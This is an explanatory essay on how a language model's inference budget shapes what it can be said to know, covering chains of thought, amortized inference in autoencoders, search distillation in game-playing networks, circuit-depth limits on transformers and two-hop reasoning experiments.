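# What a neural network knows in one forward pass and after extended reasoning

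## What an inference budget is

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and predicts how it continues. Training sets the network's internal numbers, called weights, which normally stay fixed afterward. Inference is the use of the trained model, for instance to answer a question. The same weights can give different answers to the same question, depending on how much computation the model does before answering. For example, a model may get a long multiplication wrong when it has to reply at once and right when it has room to write out the working. A claim that a model knows something is therefore incomplete without the model's inference budget, which is the amount of computation it may use to answer.

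### From text to answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A program cuts the input text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that represents it, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Raschka, who writes about language model design, calls these layers "transformer blocks" and lists attention and a feedforward module among their components. Attention lets the vector at one position take in information from the vectors at earlier positions. The feedforward module then transforms each position's vector separately. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state.

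After the last layer, the network turns the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One run from the input to these probabilities is a forward pass. The program draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) gives this in symbols, with x for the question, π for the model and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the answer:

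y_t ~ π( · | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

So a ten-token answer takes ten passes. In practice, the program stores and reuses much of its work on earlier tokens, so each pass needs less computation to produce the same result.

A standard transformer applies the same number of layers to every input. Ge and Liao (2026), in *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?*, find this strange for a general reasoning system, since "what's 2+2" gets as many layers as a large maze. A longer text requires more total arithmetic, but the network processes all positions in parallel through the same number of layers. If each step of a problem needs the result of the previous step, every step uses up some layers. After the last layer, the network outputs a token whether or not it has completed the steps.

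In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) trace where information can travel in such a network. Within a pass, it moves up through the layers and from earlier positions to later ones. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only through the output token. The next pass takes that token as input, so all the layers can work on it.

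A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer and then reads back as input. It helps because later passes can build on earlier ones. If the model writes down that 8,051 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 1, that remainder is available to every layer of every later pass. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) compares the text to working memory, a store for intermediate results. The store is narrow, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token carries at most about 17 bits, while the hidden state behind it usually consists of thousands of numbers. The text also doesn't hold all of the reasoning, because each token comes from a full pass, in which the layers may take several steps that are never written down. Hagendorff and Fabi (2025), in *Beyond Chains of Thought*, call these unwritten steps "reasoning leaps".

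Users first obtained chains of thought by asking for them in the prompt. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, called "thinking", before it answers. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kinds of output that led to correct answers more likely.

### The parts of the budget

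*Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) defines test-time scaling as using more computation at inference to improve a model's outputs without changing its weights. That computation can be used in quite different ways, so a budget that gives only a total leaves out most of the important information.

The developer sets the number of **layers per pass** when designing the network, and users ordinarily cannot change it. The number of layers is also a crude measure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether a normalization step, which rescales the numbers, counts as a layer, and whether an attention layer is "deeper" than a simpler one. They instead measure serial depth, the length of the longest sequence of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. The two measures roughly agree for a standard transformer, where the serial depth between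 one written token and the next is proportional to the number of layers (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026, *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*).

Some newer models run the same layers more than once within a pass. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that Raschka describes, sends its hidden states through 22 layers twice, for 44 layers of computation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may do something similar, according to a report in The Information that Kahn (2026) cites in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*. OpenAI's chief scientist has said only that the depth of its frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka points out that this could also be true of a model that had more layers and ran each once.

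A model generates each thinking token in one forward pass, which starts at the bottom layer and takes all the earlier text as input. A 60-layer model that writes 500 thinking tokens has run 30,000 layers in sequence before it starts its answer, compared with 60 for an immediate one-token reply.

**Samples.** Because the program draws tokens at random, the same question can produce a different chain and a different answer on a second try. One can collect N answers and take a majority vote, for example, or score each answer with a verifier (a separate model or program) and keep the highest-scoring one. The samples are independent, meaning that the model generates each one without access to the discoveries of the others (*BatchParScale*, 2026). Twenty chains of 500 tokens take as many passes as one chain of 10,000, but no line of reasoning runs longer than 500 tokens.

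In **tree search**, the program uses its passes on unfinished chains. It has the model propose several next steps, scores them, extends the promising ones and drops or postpones the rest. The scores usually come from a process reward model, which rates whether the current step is valid given the steps before it (*Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling*, 2026). Surveys classify the method differently. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) treats the best-known version, Tree of Thoughts, as sequential, while *Trust but Verify!* puts it among the hybrids of sequential and parallel work. The second label seems better, since a tree has both length and breadth and the program decides as it goes how to divide the passes between them.

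A system can check only the finished answer or every step. The model can do the checking itself, or a second model or a calculator can do it, in which case the budget includes computation outside the model. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* includes the limiting case of a verifier that never errs. With such a verifier, a system succeeds whenever any of its N samples contains the right answer, and much of that success is due to the verifier.

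### Is 8,051 prime?

The steps in a computation can be counted in a small example, such as factoring 8,051. In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, the number theorist Pomerance (1996) recalls a high-school contest from around 1960 that gave him five minutes to factor this number without a calculator. He was sure he could try every divisor up to about 90 in that time. But he suspected there was a clever way, spent a couple of minutes looking for it, started dividing too late and missed the problem.

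Guessing takes the least computation. You can see at a glance that 8,051 is odd, does not end in 5 and has digits that add up to 14, so it is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. That makes "prime" a tempting guess. Logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to logical statements, are designed for questions like how much probability that guess deserves at this stage.

Trial division can show whether 8,051 is prime. A number that is not prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, here about 89.7, and there are 24 primes up to that limit. The first 22, from 2 to 79, all leave remainders. The 23rd is 83, and 83 times 97 is 8,051. So 8,051 is not prime, and it takes 23 divisions to find this out. Someone without a list of primes, dividing by 2, 3, 4 and so on, would need 82.

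One multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Pomerance remarks of factoring in general that a claimed factor "may be easily checked". Trial division gives no such short proof that a number is prime, so showing that the neighbouring number 8,053 is prime takes all 24 divisions.

The clever method that Pomerance missed is also short. Since 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², it equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). He adds that this trick is quick for only a small fraction of numbers, those with a divisor near their square root. The amount of computation an answer takes therefore depends on the method as well as the question, and a budget that is ample for one method may be far too small for another.

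For a language model, the guess is one forward pass that ends in "yes" or "no". Writing out 23 divisions would take perhaps a few hundred thinking tokens. The divisions don't depend on one another, so a wide enough network could in principle do them all in a single pass. Another method, Pollard's rho, starts from 2 and repeatedly squares the last number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder on division by 8,051, which gives 5, 26, 677, 7,474, 2,839, 871. The third and sixth of these differ by 194, which shares the factor 97 with 8,051. This takes far fewer steps than trial division, but each number depends on the one before it, so extra width does not help in the same way, but extra layers or tokens do.

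Drawing more samples works differently, because the result depends on how the final answer is chosen. If 14 of 20 immediate replies are "prime" for a composite number, a majority vote returns the wrong answer despite the extra computation. If the task is to find the factors instead, and a calculator multiplies each proposed pair, one correct sample in 20 is enough. A tree search could start one branch with trial division and another with nearby squares, then use more passes on the branch that scored better.

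Whether a model knows that 8,051 is not prime depends partly on which of these budgets we count. One reason to count only a single pass is that its answer must in some sense have been in the model already, but a right answer to a yes-or-no question can be luck. Allowing thinking tokens removes most of the luck, because the model has to work through the problem, but it also blurs the line between knowing an answer and knowing how to find one. On a five-minute budget, Pomerance did not know the factors, but with a few more minutes he presumably would have. A model that can only confirm 83 × 97 when shown the product knows the fact less well than one that finds the factors unaided, though it still has some knowledge of it. Unlimited samples with a reliable checker are too generous a budget, because a program that draws whole numbers at random from 2 to 89 and tests each one will find 83 after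 88 draws on average, and drawing at random takes no knowledge of arithmetic.

### Why the budget matters for eliciting knowledge

The choice of inference budget matters for training a system to state what a model knows. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, imagine a model that guards a diamond by predicting what a camera in the vault will show after each possible sequence of actions. If a sequence leads to tampering with the camera, an accurate prediction of the picture seems to require that the model has worked out the tampering internally. They call this model the predictor and add a reporter, which shares the predictor's computation about what is going on and learns to answer questions about it. Training the reporter to state what the predictor knows requires specifying how much computation counts. Suppose the vault's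 lock opens to the larger prime factor of 8,051, and the predictor's forward pass represents the number 8,051 but never computes 97. A reporter that answers "unknown" when asked for the code is correct if knowledge means what one pass computes, and training should reward it. If knowledge includes what a few hundred tokens of thinking would produce, the same answer omits something the predictor knows, and training should penalize it.

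Without a limit on inference, a model would count as knowing everything it could eventually work out. That standard amounts to logical omniscience, the unrealistic property of believing every logical consequence of one's beliefs. By that standard, anyone who understands multiplication already knows the prime factors of every number, including the very long numbers that protect encrypted messages because their factors are so hard to find.

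## Amortized inference and the amortization gap

Factoring 8,051 by trial division takes 23 divisions, but someone who remembers the factors needs none. Training gives a neural network a similar advantage on a larger scale, because the heavy computation happens once and the weights keep some of the benefit for every later input. In amortized inference, developers deliberately train a network to output the result of an inference directly, so it doesn't repeat the work for each input. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, describe this as doing computation upfront in return for fast answers to many later queries. The term comes from accounting, where a firm amortizes a large cost by spreading it over many years.

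A network's fast answer is usually worse than one worked out from scratch for the same input. In variational autoencoders, this difference, called the amortization gap, has an exact definition. If extended reasoning improves a language model's answers as fresh optimization improves an autoencoder's inference, the same definition might measure how much a single forward pass leaves out.

### The bound and the two gaps

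A variational autoencoder is a pair of networks trained together to model data such as images. One of them, the decoder, takes a hidden variable z drawn from a simple distribution p(z) and assigns a probability p(x|z) to each possible image x. After training on handwritten digits, z might represent features such as slant and thickness.

Inference goes in the other direction, from an image to the values of z that probably produced it. Bayes' rule gives the exact answer, which is called the posterior:

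p(z|x) = p(z) p(x|z) / p(x)

The denominator adds up p(z) p(x|z) over every possible z. When z takes few values, a program can go through them all, but the calculation is generally intractable when z is a vector of real numbers (Kim, Wiseman and Rush, 2018, *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language*).

Variational inference approximates the posterior p(z|x) instead of computing it exactly. It takes a simpler distribution q(z), typically a Gaussian with a separate mean and variance for each coordinate of z, and adjusts it to resemble the posterior. The usual measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p), which is the average of log q(z) − log p(z|x) over values of z drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

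That formula contains the posterior, the very thing nobody can compute, but a little algebra gets around this. For every z, p(x) = p(x,z) / p(z|x), where p(x,z) is short for p(z) p(x|z). Taking logarithms, adding and subtracting log q(z), and averaging over q gives

log p(x) = E_q[log p(x,z) − log q(z)] + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z|x))

where E_q means the average under q. The first term on the right is the variational bound, L[q]. The divergence is never negative, so L[q] never exceeds log p(x). And log p(x) does not depend on q, so any change to q that raises L[q] lowers the divergence by the same amount. Computing L[q] takes only p(x,z), which the decoder supplies.

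One way to use this is to raise the bound separately for each image, which takes many optimization steps every time. A variational autoencoder has a second network for the job, the encoder, which reads x and outputs the means and variances of q in one forward pass, with the same weights for every image. Let q now stand for the encoder's output on some image, and q* for the best distribution of the same form, such as the best Gaussian. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split the total shortfall, the inference gap, in two:

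log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q*]) + (L[q*] − L[q])

The first bracket is the approximation gap, the loss that remains even with the best Gaussian when the posterior is not Gaussian, for instance because it has two peaks. The second bracket is the amortization gap, the loss from using a shared network's output instead of a fresh optimization for each input. It also equals KL(q‖p) − KL(q*‖p). Since log p(x) does not appear in the second bracket, one can measure the amortization gap without the exact posterior, given a bound to maximize and an optimizer good enough to find the maximum.

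### Two inputs, one output

Suppose z has only two values: a handwritten mark is either a seven or a one. For one mark the exact posterior probability of a seven is 0.9, for another it is 0.2, and the two marks are equally common. An encoder that maps both to the same internal state has to output a single probability q for both, and training minimizes the average

½ KL(q‖0.9) + ½ KL(q‖0.2)

The best q has odds equal to the geometric mean of the exact odds, 9 to 1 and 1 to 4. That mean is √(9 × ¼) = 1.5, so q = 0.6. The divergence is 0.31 nats for the first mark and 0.38 for the second, or about 0.35 on average. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) If q were chosen separately for each mark, it could match each exact posterior, so the approximation gap is zero and the whole 0.35 is amortization gap.

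Bayer, Soelch and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models*, prove the general rule that the shared output that minimizes the average divergence is a product of the exact posteriors, rescaled to sum to one. This product can peak sharply in a region where none of the posteriors has much probability. The paper studies a different cause of the problem, which is that designers of sequence models often leave part of the input, such as later observations, out of what the encoder receives. No encoder, however large, can then distinguish two cases that differ only in the missing part. Bayer and colleagues call this loss a conditioning gap and distinguish it from the amortization gap.

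Either cause can produce the answer 0.6. If the encoder receives both marks in full but its weights blur them together, more computation on the same marks can recover 0.9 and 0.2. If it receives only a thumbnail on which the marks look alike, no computation on the thumbnail can tell them apart, and the best available probability is their average, 0.55. Similarly, a language model may be unsure of an answer because it needs to think longer or because it lacks the facts.

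### How large the gaps are

Cremer and colleagues trained autoencoders on three sets of small pictures: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) and a version of CIFAR-10 (color photographs) with each color value rounded to 0 or 1. To find q*, they ignored the encoder's output and optimized a Gaussian for each image from scratch until the bound stopped improving. This takes a lot of computation, so they did it for 1,000 training images from each of the first two sets and only 100 from CIFAR. They then repeated the first two experiments with a larger encoder, with 500 units in each hidden layer instead of 200. The gaps below are in nats per image.

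| Images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Amortization gap, larger encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.11 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.06 | 4.22 | 3.09 |
| CIFAR, rounded | 14.75 | 37.47 | not run |

Amortization accounts for about half of the inference gap on MNIST, 58% on Fashion-MNIST and 72% on CIFAR. Cremer and colleagues conclude that amortization is likely to be the main source of error when the data are hard to model. With a more flexible q, the approximation gap on CIFAR was 1.60 nats, while the amortization gap was 42.12 nats. A larger encoder cut the amortization gap by 17% on MNIST and 27% on Fashion-MNIST but did not shrink the approximation gap.

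These comparisons involve separately trained models, whose decoders also differ. In a cleaner experiment, they trained one autoencoder on MNIST, froze its decoder, and replaced its encoder with newly trained ones that had no hidden layers. Every exact posterior therefore stayed the same. The amortization gap was 43.22 nats for a plain Gaussian and 12.86 nats when the encoder's output went through a few extra learned transformations. More computation on the same image could recover nearly everything that the weak encoder lost.

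These results are all for training images. On clothing images held out from training, the larger encoder did noticeably worse than a smaller one with extra transformations, because it had overfitted. In *Amortized Inference Regularization*, Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) deliberately restricted the encoder, for example by adding noise to its input so that similar images had to get similar outputs. On test images, this reduced the total inference gap from 8.54 to 6.34 nats on MNIST and from 28.90 to 23.40 on a set of silhouettes, but the gap rose slightly on OMNIGLOT, a set of handwritten characters. An encoder can apparently become better at inference on its training images while becoming worse on new ones.

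Later work has mostly refined this breakdown of the loss or applied it to other kinds of network. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026) adds an optimization gap, the part of the loss that remains because training has not yet found the best encoder of its kind. Neural processes are networks that predict a whole function from a few known points. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) reports that their amortization gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of points, and at close to 1/n² if the network also averages products of features. So part of the loss depends on how the network summarizes its input, and making the same design larger would not necessarily remove it. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) offers a test for whether an error arose in the summary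 or in the inference that uses it.

### Starting from the encoder's answer

There is an obvious compromise between the encoder and a fresh optimization, which is to use both. The program runs the encoder once, treats the result as a first guess and then takes gradient steps to raise the bound for that one image. Shu, Bui and colleagues (2019), in *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference*, write the procedure as

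λ₀ = f(x), λᵢ₊₁ = λᵢ + η · (gradient of L at λᵢ)

where λ holds the means and variances of q, f is the encoder and η is a step size. For the mark whose exact posterior is 0.9, the first guess is 0.6 and the steps move it up towards 0.9. The encoder's weights stay as they were.

The first guess is useful even when plenty of computation is available. *Amortized Set Prediction for Inverse IFS Reconstruction from Density Maps* (2026) describes a network that takes an image of a fractal and predicts the equations that generate it in one pass. Optimization that started from this prediction beat optimization from a random start, even when the latter had twice the budget. On an outside benchmark that broke several assumptions of the training data, the refined predictions matched the average accuracy of a leading per-image optimizer and failed less often. However, that optimizer fitted most images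 more closely.

Reasoning after a first guess resembles this refinement. The weights supply a quick answer, and extra passes improve it for that question only. But each refinement step follows the gradient of L, which the program can compute, and the process settles near a fixed optimum. A chain of thought usually has no such quantity to follow. The network that produced the guess also writes each later step, with no outside check on whether the step helped, so a chain can move away from a correct guess. Reasoning models also often start without writing a guess.

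### Game-playing networks with and without search

Tree search in board games is closer to refinement, because the rules of the game determine who has won. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, has a network that takes a position and, in one pass, outputs a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of who will win, v. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues combine this network with Monte Carlo tree search in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Each simulation follows a line of moves from the current position, preferring moves that have turned out well so far, that the network rates as probable and that earlier simulations have rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a position new to the tree, the program runs the network on it and updates its estimates for the moves that led there. After many simulations, the program chooses a move according to how often the search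 visited each one.

The same network can also play without searching, by making the move it rates most probable. Silver and colleagues compared the two versions in a tournament with five seconds per move. The raw network had an Elo rating of 3,055, and the network with search had 5,185. A 200-point lead in Elo means a 75% chance of winning, so taken literally, this gap means the raw network would win about one game in 200,000.

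Training narrows the difference by pushing the search results back into the network. The program plays against itself with search, and records for each position the search's move probabilities, π, and the eventual winner, z. Training then adjusts the weights θ to minimize

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

in which the last term keeps the weights small. The middle term is smallest when p equals π, so the network learns to produce in one pass the preferences that the search needed 1,600 simulations to find. The next round of search then starts from a better network and finds better moves, which become the new targets.

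The network began with random weights and trained only on its own games, whose results follow from the rules of Go. The rules therefore already implied everything it learned, and a logically omniscient player would have gained nothing from the training. But after 40 days, the raw network played almost as well as AlphaGo Fan, the program that had beaten the European champion in 2015. AlphaGo Fan scored 3,144 in the same tournament while searching on 176 graphics processors. Training had greatly increased the network's single-pass knowledge of Go without adding any new facts about the world.

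Chess shows the same pattern. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a rating of 1,777 for AlphaZero, a relative of AlphaGo Zero, when it uses only the part of its network that proposes moves, and 2,470 when it adds 400 search simulations. The corresponding ratings for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, are 2,292 and 2,858. Ratings from different tournaments are not comparable, so these results don't show whether search matters more in Go than in chess.

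Ruoss and colleagues also trained a transformer to predict the evaluations of Stockfish, a leading chess engine that uses search. They generated the training labels by running Stockfish for 50 milliseconds on each legal move in some 530 million positions, which took the equivalent of about 8,864 days of computing. Their largest model, with 16 layers, solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles and reached a rating of 2,299 in the tournament, compared with 99.8% and 2,711 for the Stockfish that produced the labels. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, so memorization cannot explain the result. Although the model is called searchless, it evaluates each legal move separately, and one decision takes about 30 passes. These can run in parallel, which keeps the serial depth at that of one pass.

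Newer networks are stronger, according to their developers. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a 15-layer Leela network whose single-pass play is grandmaster-level, according to the title. The paper's match evidence is thin. BT4 won all five games, but only against one human rated a little over 2,100, far below a typical grandmaster.

Search continues to help long after the first pass. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that, in one test, a network with frozen weights gained about 81 Elo points for each doubling of search. At 600 visits (roughly, positions examined), it chose the same move as its own 10,000-visit search in only 72.4% of positions.

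Developers can apply the same method to a language model by training it to immediately give the answers it reaches after long chains of thought. This is a form of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs or on its own slower ones. Training on the factorization of 8,051 might only store the factors 83 and 97, which doesn't help with any other number. It might instead improve the computation in a forward pass, as seems to have happened in chess. The gain should then extend to questions outside the training set, so a test needs such questions to distinguish the two outcomes. Even the better outcome has limits, partly because a pass has a fixed number of layers.

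### Does a language model have a gap?

Strictly speaking, a plain language model has no amortization gap. A variational autoencoder has an exact posterior because its designers wrote down a hidden variable z and a joint distribution p(x,z). A plain language model has no hidden variable, as Kim and colleagues point out about the recurrent networks that came before transformers. Its output is by definition its probability for the next token, not an approximation to something else that the model specifies.

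One possible stand-in for the posterior is the distribution that produced the training text. Learning to predict tokens pushes the model's probabilities towards that distribution, and the gap would be the remaining divergence. Training minimizes the divergence in the other direction, KL(p‖q), so a model that could not distinguish the two handwritten marks would output 0.55, the plain average, instead of 0.6. But nobody can compute the true distribution of text for a new question. That distribution also reflects the mistakes people make when they write about prime numbers, and a model may differ from it because it lacks information as easily as because it lacks computing time.

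A more tractable candidate is the model's own answer after thinking. With x for the question, c for a chain of thought and a for the answer, the model assigns each answer the probability

P(a|x) = Σ_c π(c|x) π(a|x,c)

which adds up, over all possible chains, the probability of writing the chain times the probability of the answer that follows. Sampling many chains and counting the answers gives an estimate. Suppose a model with no thinking tokens gives "prime" a probability of 0.7 for 8,051, and that after thinking the figure is 0.1. The divergence of the quick answer from the considered one is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.1) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.9), or 1.03 nats.

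This number measures only how much the quick and considered answers disagree. The neighbouring 8,053 is prime. If the chains for that number kept repeating an arithmetic slip and moved the probability of "prime" from 0.7 to 0.1, the formula would again give 1.03 nats, although the quick answer was better. The considered answer also depends on how long the chains are allowed to be. The frozen chess network has the same problem, because its 10,000-visit search is an arbitrary reference point. A longer search would presumably change some of the chosen moves too.

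The analogy holds up in one respect, because an autoencoder's exact posterior can be wrong, just as a language model's considered answer can. The posterior is exact only relative to the decoder, so if the decoder models sevens badly, the exact posterior will be wrong about real sevens. The amortization gap is the distance between the quick answer and the best answer the rest of the model supports, which is roughly what we want to measure when comparing a language model's answers with and without extended reasoning. However, the decoder and Bayes' rule determine that best answer regardless of the amount of computation, while a language model's considered answer can change with the amount of reasoning.

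Research on people suggests building the missing target into the task. In *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Gershman and Goodman (2014) told 146 participants about a hierarchy of military officers. The general defects with probability 0.5, and every other officer defects with probability 0.7 if his superior defects and 0.3 if not. These probabilities determine an exact posterior for every question about who has defected, and the participants' answers tracked those posteriors closely overall (correlation 0.92). The experiment depended on two questions, whether a middle-ranking officer has defected, given what his two subordinates did, and whether the general has. Answering the first is a step in answering the second.

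Among participants who got the easier question first, answers to it correlated with answers to the harder one at 0.28. Among those who got it second, the correlation was not significant. In a second experiment, people also answered the harder question faster when the easier one came first. These effects are modest, and the correlation accounts for only about 8% of the variation between people. But they suggest that people store the result of an inference and reuse it, errors included, so a later quick answer depends on what they have worked out before.

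A similar measurement is possible for language models when a task has a known answer or a reliable way to score one. Measuring the amortization gap doesn't require an exact posterior, only a score that can be improved separately for each input. For example, multiplication can check a proposed factorization of 8,051. On tasks like this, the drop in accuracy from a long reasoning budget to a single pass is a meaningful measurement, provided that the budget is stated. When answers can't be scored, comparing budgets shows only how much the model's answers changed with more reasoning.

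## How much a model can work out in one forward pass

Training can move a computation out of the chain of thought and into the weights only if the computation fits inside one forward pass. A longer question lets the model do more work in parallel but doesn't add layers. In a 60-layer model, a sequence of dependent steps can therefore run through at most 60 layers before the model starts to answer.

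Pollard's rho, the factoring method that found 97 in 8,051 by repeated squaring, illustrates the limit. Suppose a network needs four layers for each round of squaring a number, adding 1 and taking the remainder. Sixty layers then allow 15 rounds, and 8,051 took six. The number of rounds grows roughly with the square root of the smallest factor, so a number whose smallest factor is near a million takes about a thousand. No training could fit that many rounds into 60 layers, though a method that needs fewer sequential steps might exist.

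### What bounded depth rules out

A proof that a problem is too deep for one pass must rule out every method, including those nobody has invented. Complexity theorists do this with Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates that turn input bits into an answer. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of its longest path from input to output.

TC⁰ is the class of problems solved by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input length n grows and whose size grows no faster than some power of n. Each gate may read any number of inputs, and some are majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1 and so make counting easy. Without majority gates, the class shrinks to AC⁰. NC¹ circuits allow only two inputs per gate, but their depth can grow with the logarithm of n. NC¹ contains everything in TC⁰, and most theorists believe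 it contains more, though nobody has proved this.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers looks much like a TC⁰ circuit, since attention lets each position read all the earlier ones in a single step. Earlier proofs had shown that such a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it keeps its numbers to about log n bits. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a chain of intermediate tokens adds:

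| Tokens before the answer, for input length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need no more than about log n memory |
| About n | All regular languages, but nothing that needs more than about n memory |
| Up to any power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

Regular languages are the problems that a machine with a fixed set of internal states can solve by reading the input once. One example is tracking a ball under one of three cups through n swaps. With a chain of thought, the transformer writes down the ball's position after each swap and reads it back before the next.

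The limits in the table hold for any transformer with that precision. The positive results hold for an idealized design, in which each attention head spreads its weight equally over the positions it selects and the normalization step can act on part of a vector. They show that suitable weights exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal caution that training may not find them. The claim that some regular languages need a chain of thought assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, which is believed but not proved.

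In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove one limit on a single pass without relying on an unproven conjecture. They assume that the network stores each number in a fixed number of bits and rounds after every addition, which is closer to how real models run. A transformer with fixed depth then falls within AC⁰. A classic theorem shows that parity, the question of whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s, is outside AC⁰. So for long enough strings, such a transformer can't compute parity in one pass, but it can with a chain of thought, by writing the running answer after each bit.

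The general result is that a chain of T tokens can reproduce any circuit with T gates. In each pass, the transformer uses attention to look up the two inputs of one gate, computes the gate's output and outputs it as a token. The proof allows different weights for each input length, so it doesn't show that a single network works at every length. A chain of only about log n tokens keeps the transformer within AC⁰, because the chain has so few possible contents that a wide circuit can try them all in parallel.

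For networks with log n bits of precision, Li and colleagues rely on the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. If it holds, no single pass can compose a long series of permutations of five objects. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) avoids the conjecture by limiting the network's width. For any fixed L, an L-layer transformer needs vectors whose length grows as a power of n to apply L functions in sequence to an input of n tokens. One extra layer makes the task exponentially easier.

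According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results on transformers without a chain of thought put them inside TC⁰. But these results concern inputs that grow without limit. For questions of up to 20 tokens, a large enough network could in principle store every answer, so the theorems don't give the length at which a particular 60-layer model starts to fail.

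### Where small networks fail

He, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured that length in *Ceiling of a Task*. Their main task is to multiply n elements of the mathematical group A₅, which amounts to tracking an icosahedron's orientation through n rotations, each chosen from 60. A random guess is right one time in 60. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, circuits of fixed depth do no better than guessing once n is large.

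Small transformers were trained without a chain of thought, but with the correct running product as a training target at every position. They computed the product correctly for up to about 8 rotations with 2 layers, 30 with 4 layers and 110 with 8 layers. Each layer therefore handles several rotations, probably because multiplication allows regrouping. A network can multiply neighbouring pairs in parallel, then multiply the results, and so on. No such regrouping is known for Pollard's rho. So the number of layers limits only the steps that must be done one after another, and there may be far fewer of these than the steps a person would write down.

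Networks trained to write the running product solved problems of every length up to 128. When He and colleagues replaced the finished chain with filler or random tokens, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing.

A network can also fail to learn a computation that its depth allows. For another group of 60 elements, a circuit of fixed depth can compute the product, yet the networks without a chain reached only 25% accuracy at length 128. To separate this kind of failure from a lack of depth, Li and colleagues trained some networks with "hints". These networks had to output the intermediate results during training but could not read them back. They received as much information in training as the networks with a chain, but still did much worse on permutations and on repeated squaring modulo a prime, especially when they had few layers. The chain's advantage must therefore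 come largely from reading the results back.

### Two facts in one pass

The simplest test of whether a model can reason in steps over stored knowledge is a two-hop question, which requires using one fact to look up another. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" in one forward pass, a model has to identify John Lennon, called the bridge entity, and then recall that his spouse is Yoko Ono. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that models often answer each half correctly but still fail on the whole question. In some of those studies, the bridge entity appears in the hidden states, but the higher layers often don't use it.

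The order of storage could explain this. If the model stores the fact about *Imagine* in layer 20 and the fact about Lennon's marriage in layer 10, it finds Lennon only after passing the layer it needs next. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) point out in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that facts spread evenly over the layers would be in the right order half the time. Storage order alone would therefore leave accuracy at around 50%.

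To rule out memorized answers, a danger when so many web pages mention Lennon and Ono together, they invented 693 sets of three names, each with a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's birth city. In one set, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. They then fine-tuned (trained further) four models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, on 30 paraphrases of each question. For 450 of the sets, the training data included the two-hop question with its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, the data included only the separate facts, and they used the two-hop questions as the test.

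All four models recalled the separate facts and did well on the test when they could reason step by step. Without step-by-step reasoning, they scored no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues then controlled the order in which Llama stored the facts by training the first facts into its lower layers and the second facts into later ones, but accuracy stayed close to chance. An extra training signal that pushed the model to represent the bridge entity in its tenth layer didn't help either.

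However, the models did answer immediately when the two invented facts had appeared together in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with a real one from their original training. For example, after learning that Kevin's favorite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favorite language. The models can clearly do two lookups in one pass, so the failure on purely invented facts probably comes from how fine-tuning stores them. Balesni and colleagues conclude that such tests can produce false failures as easily as false successes.

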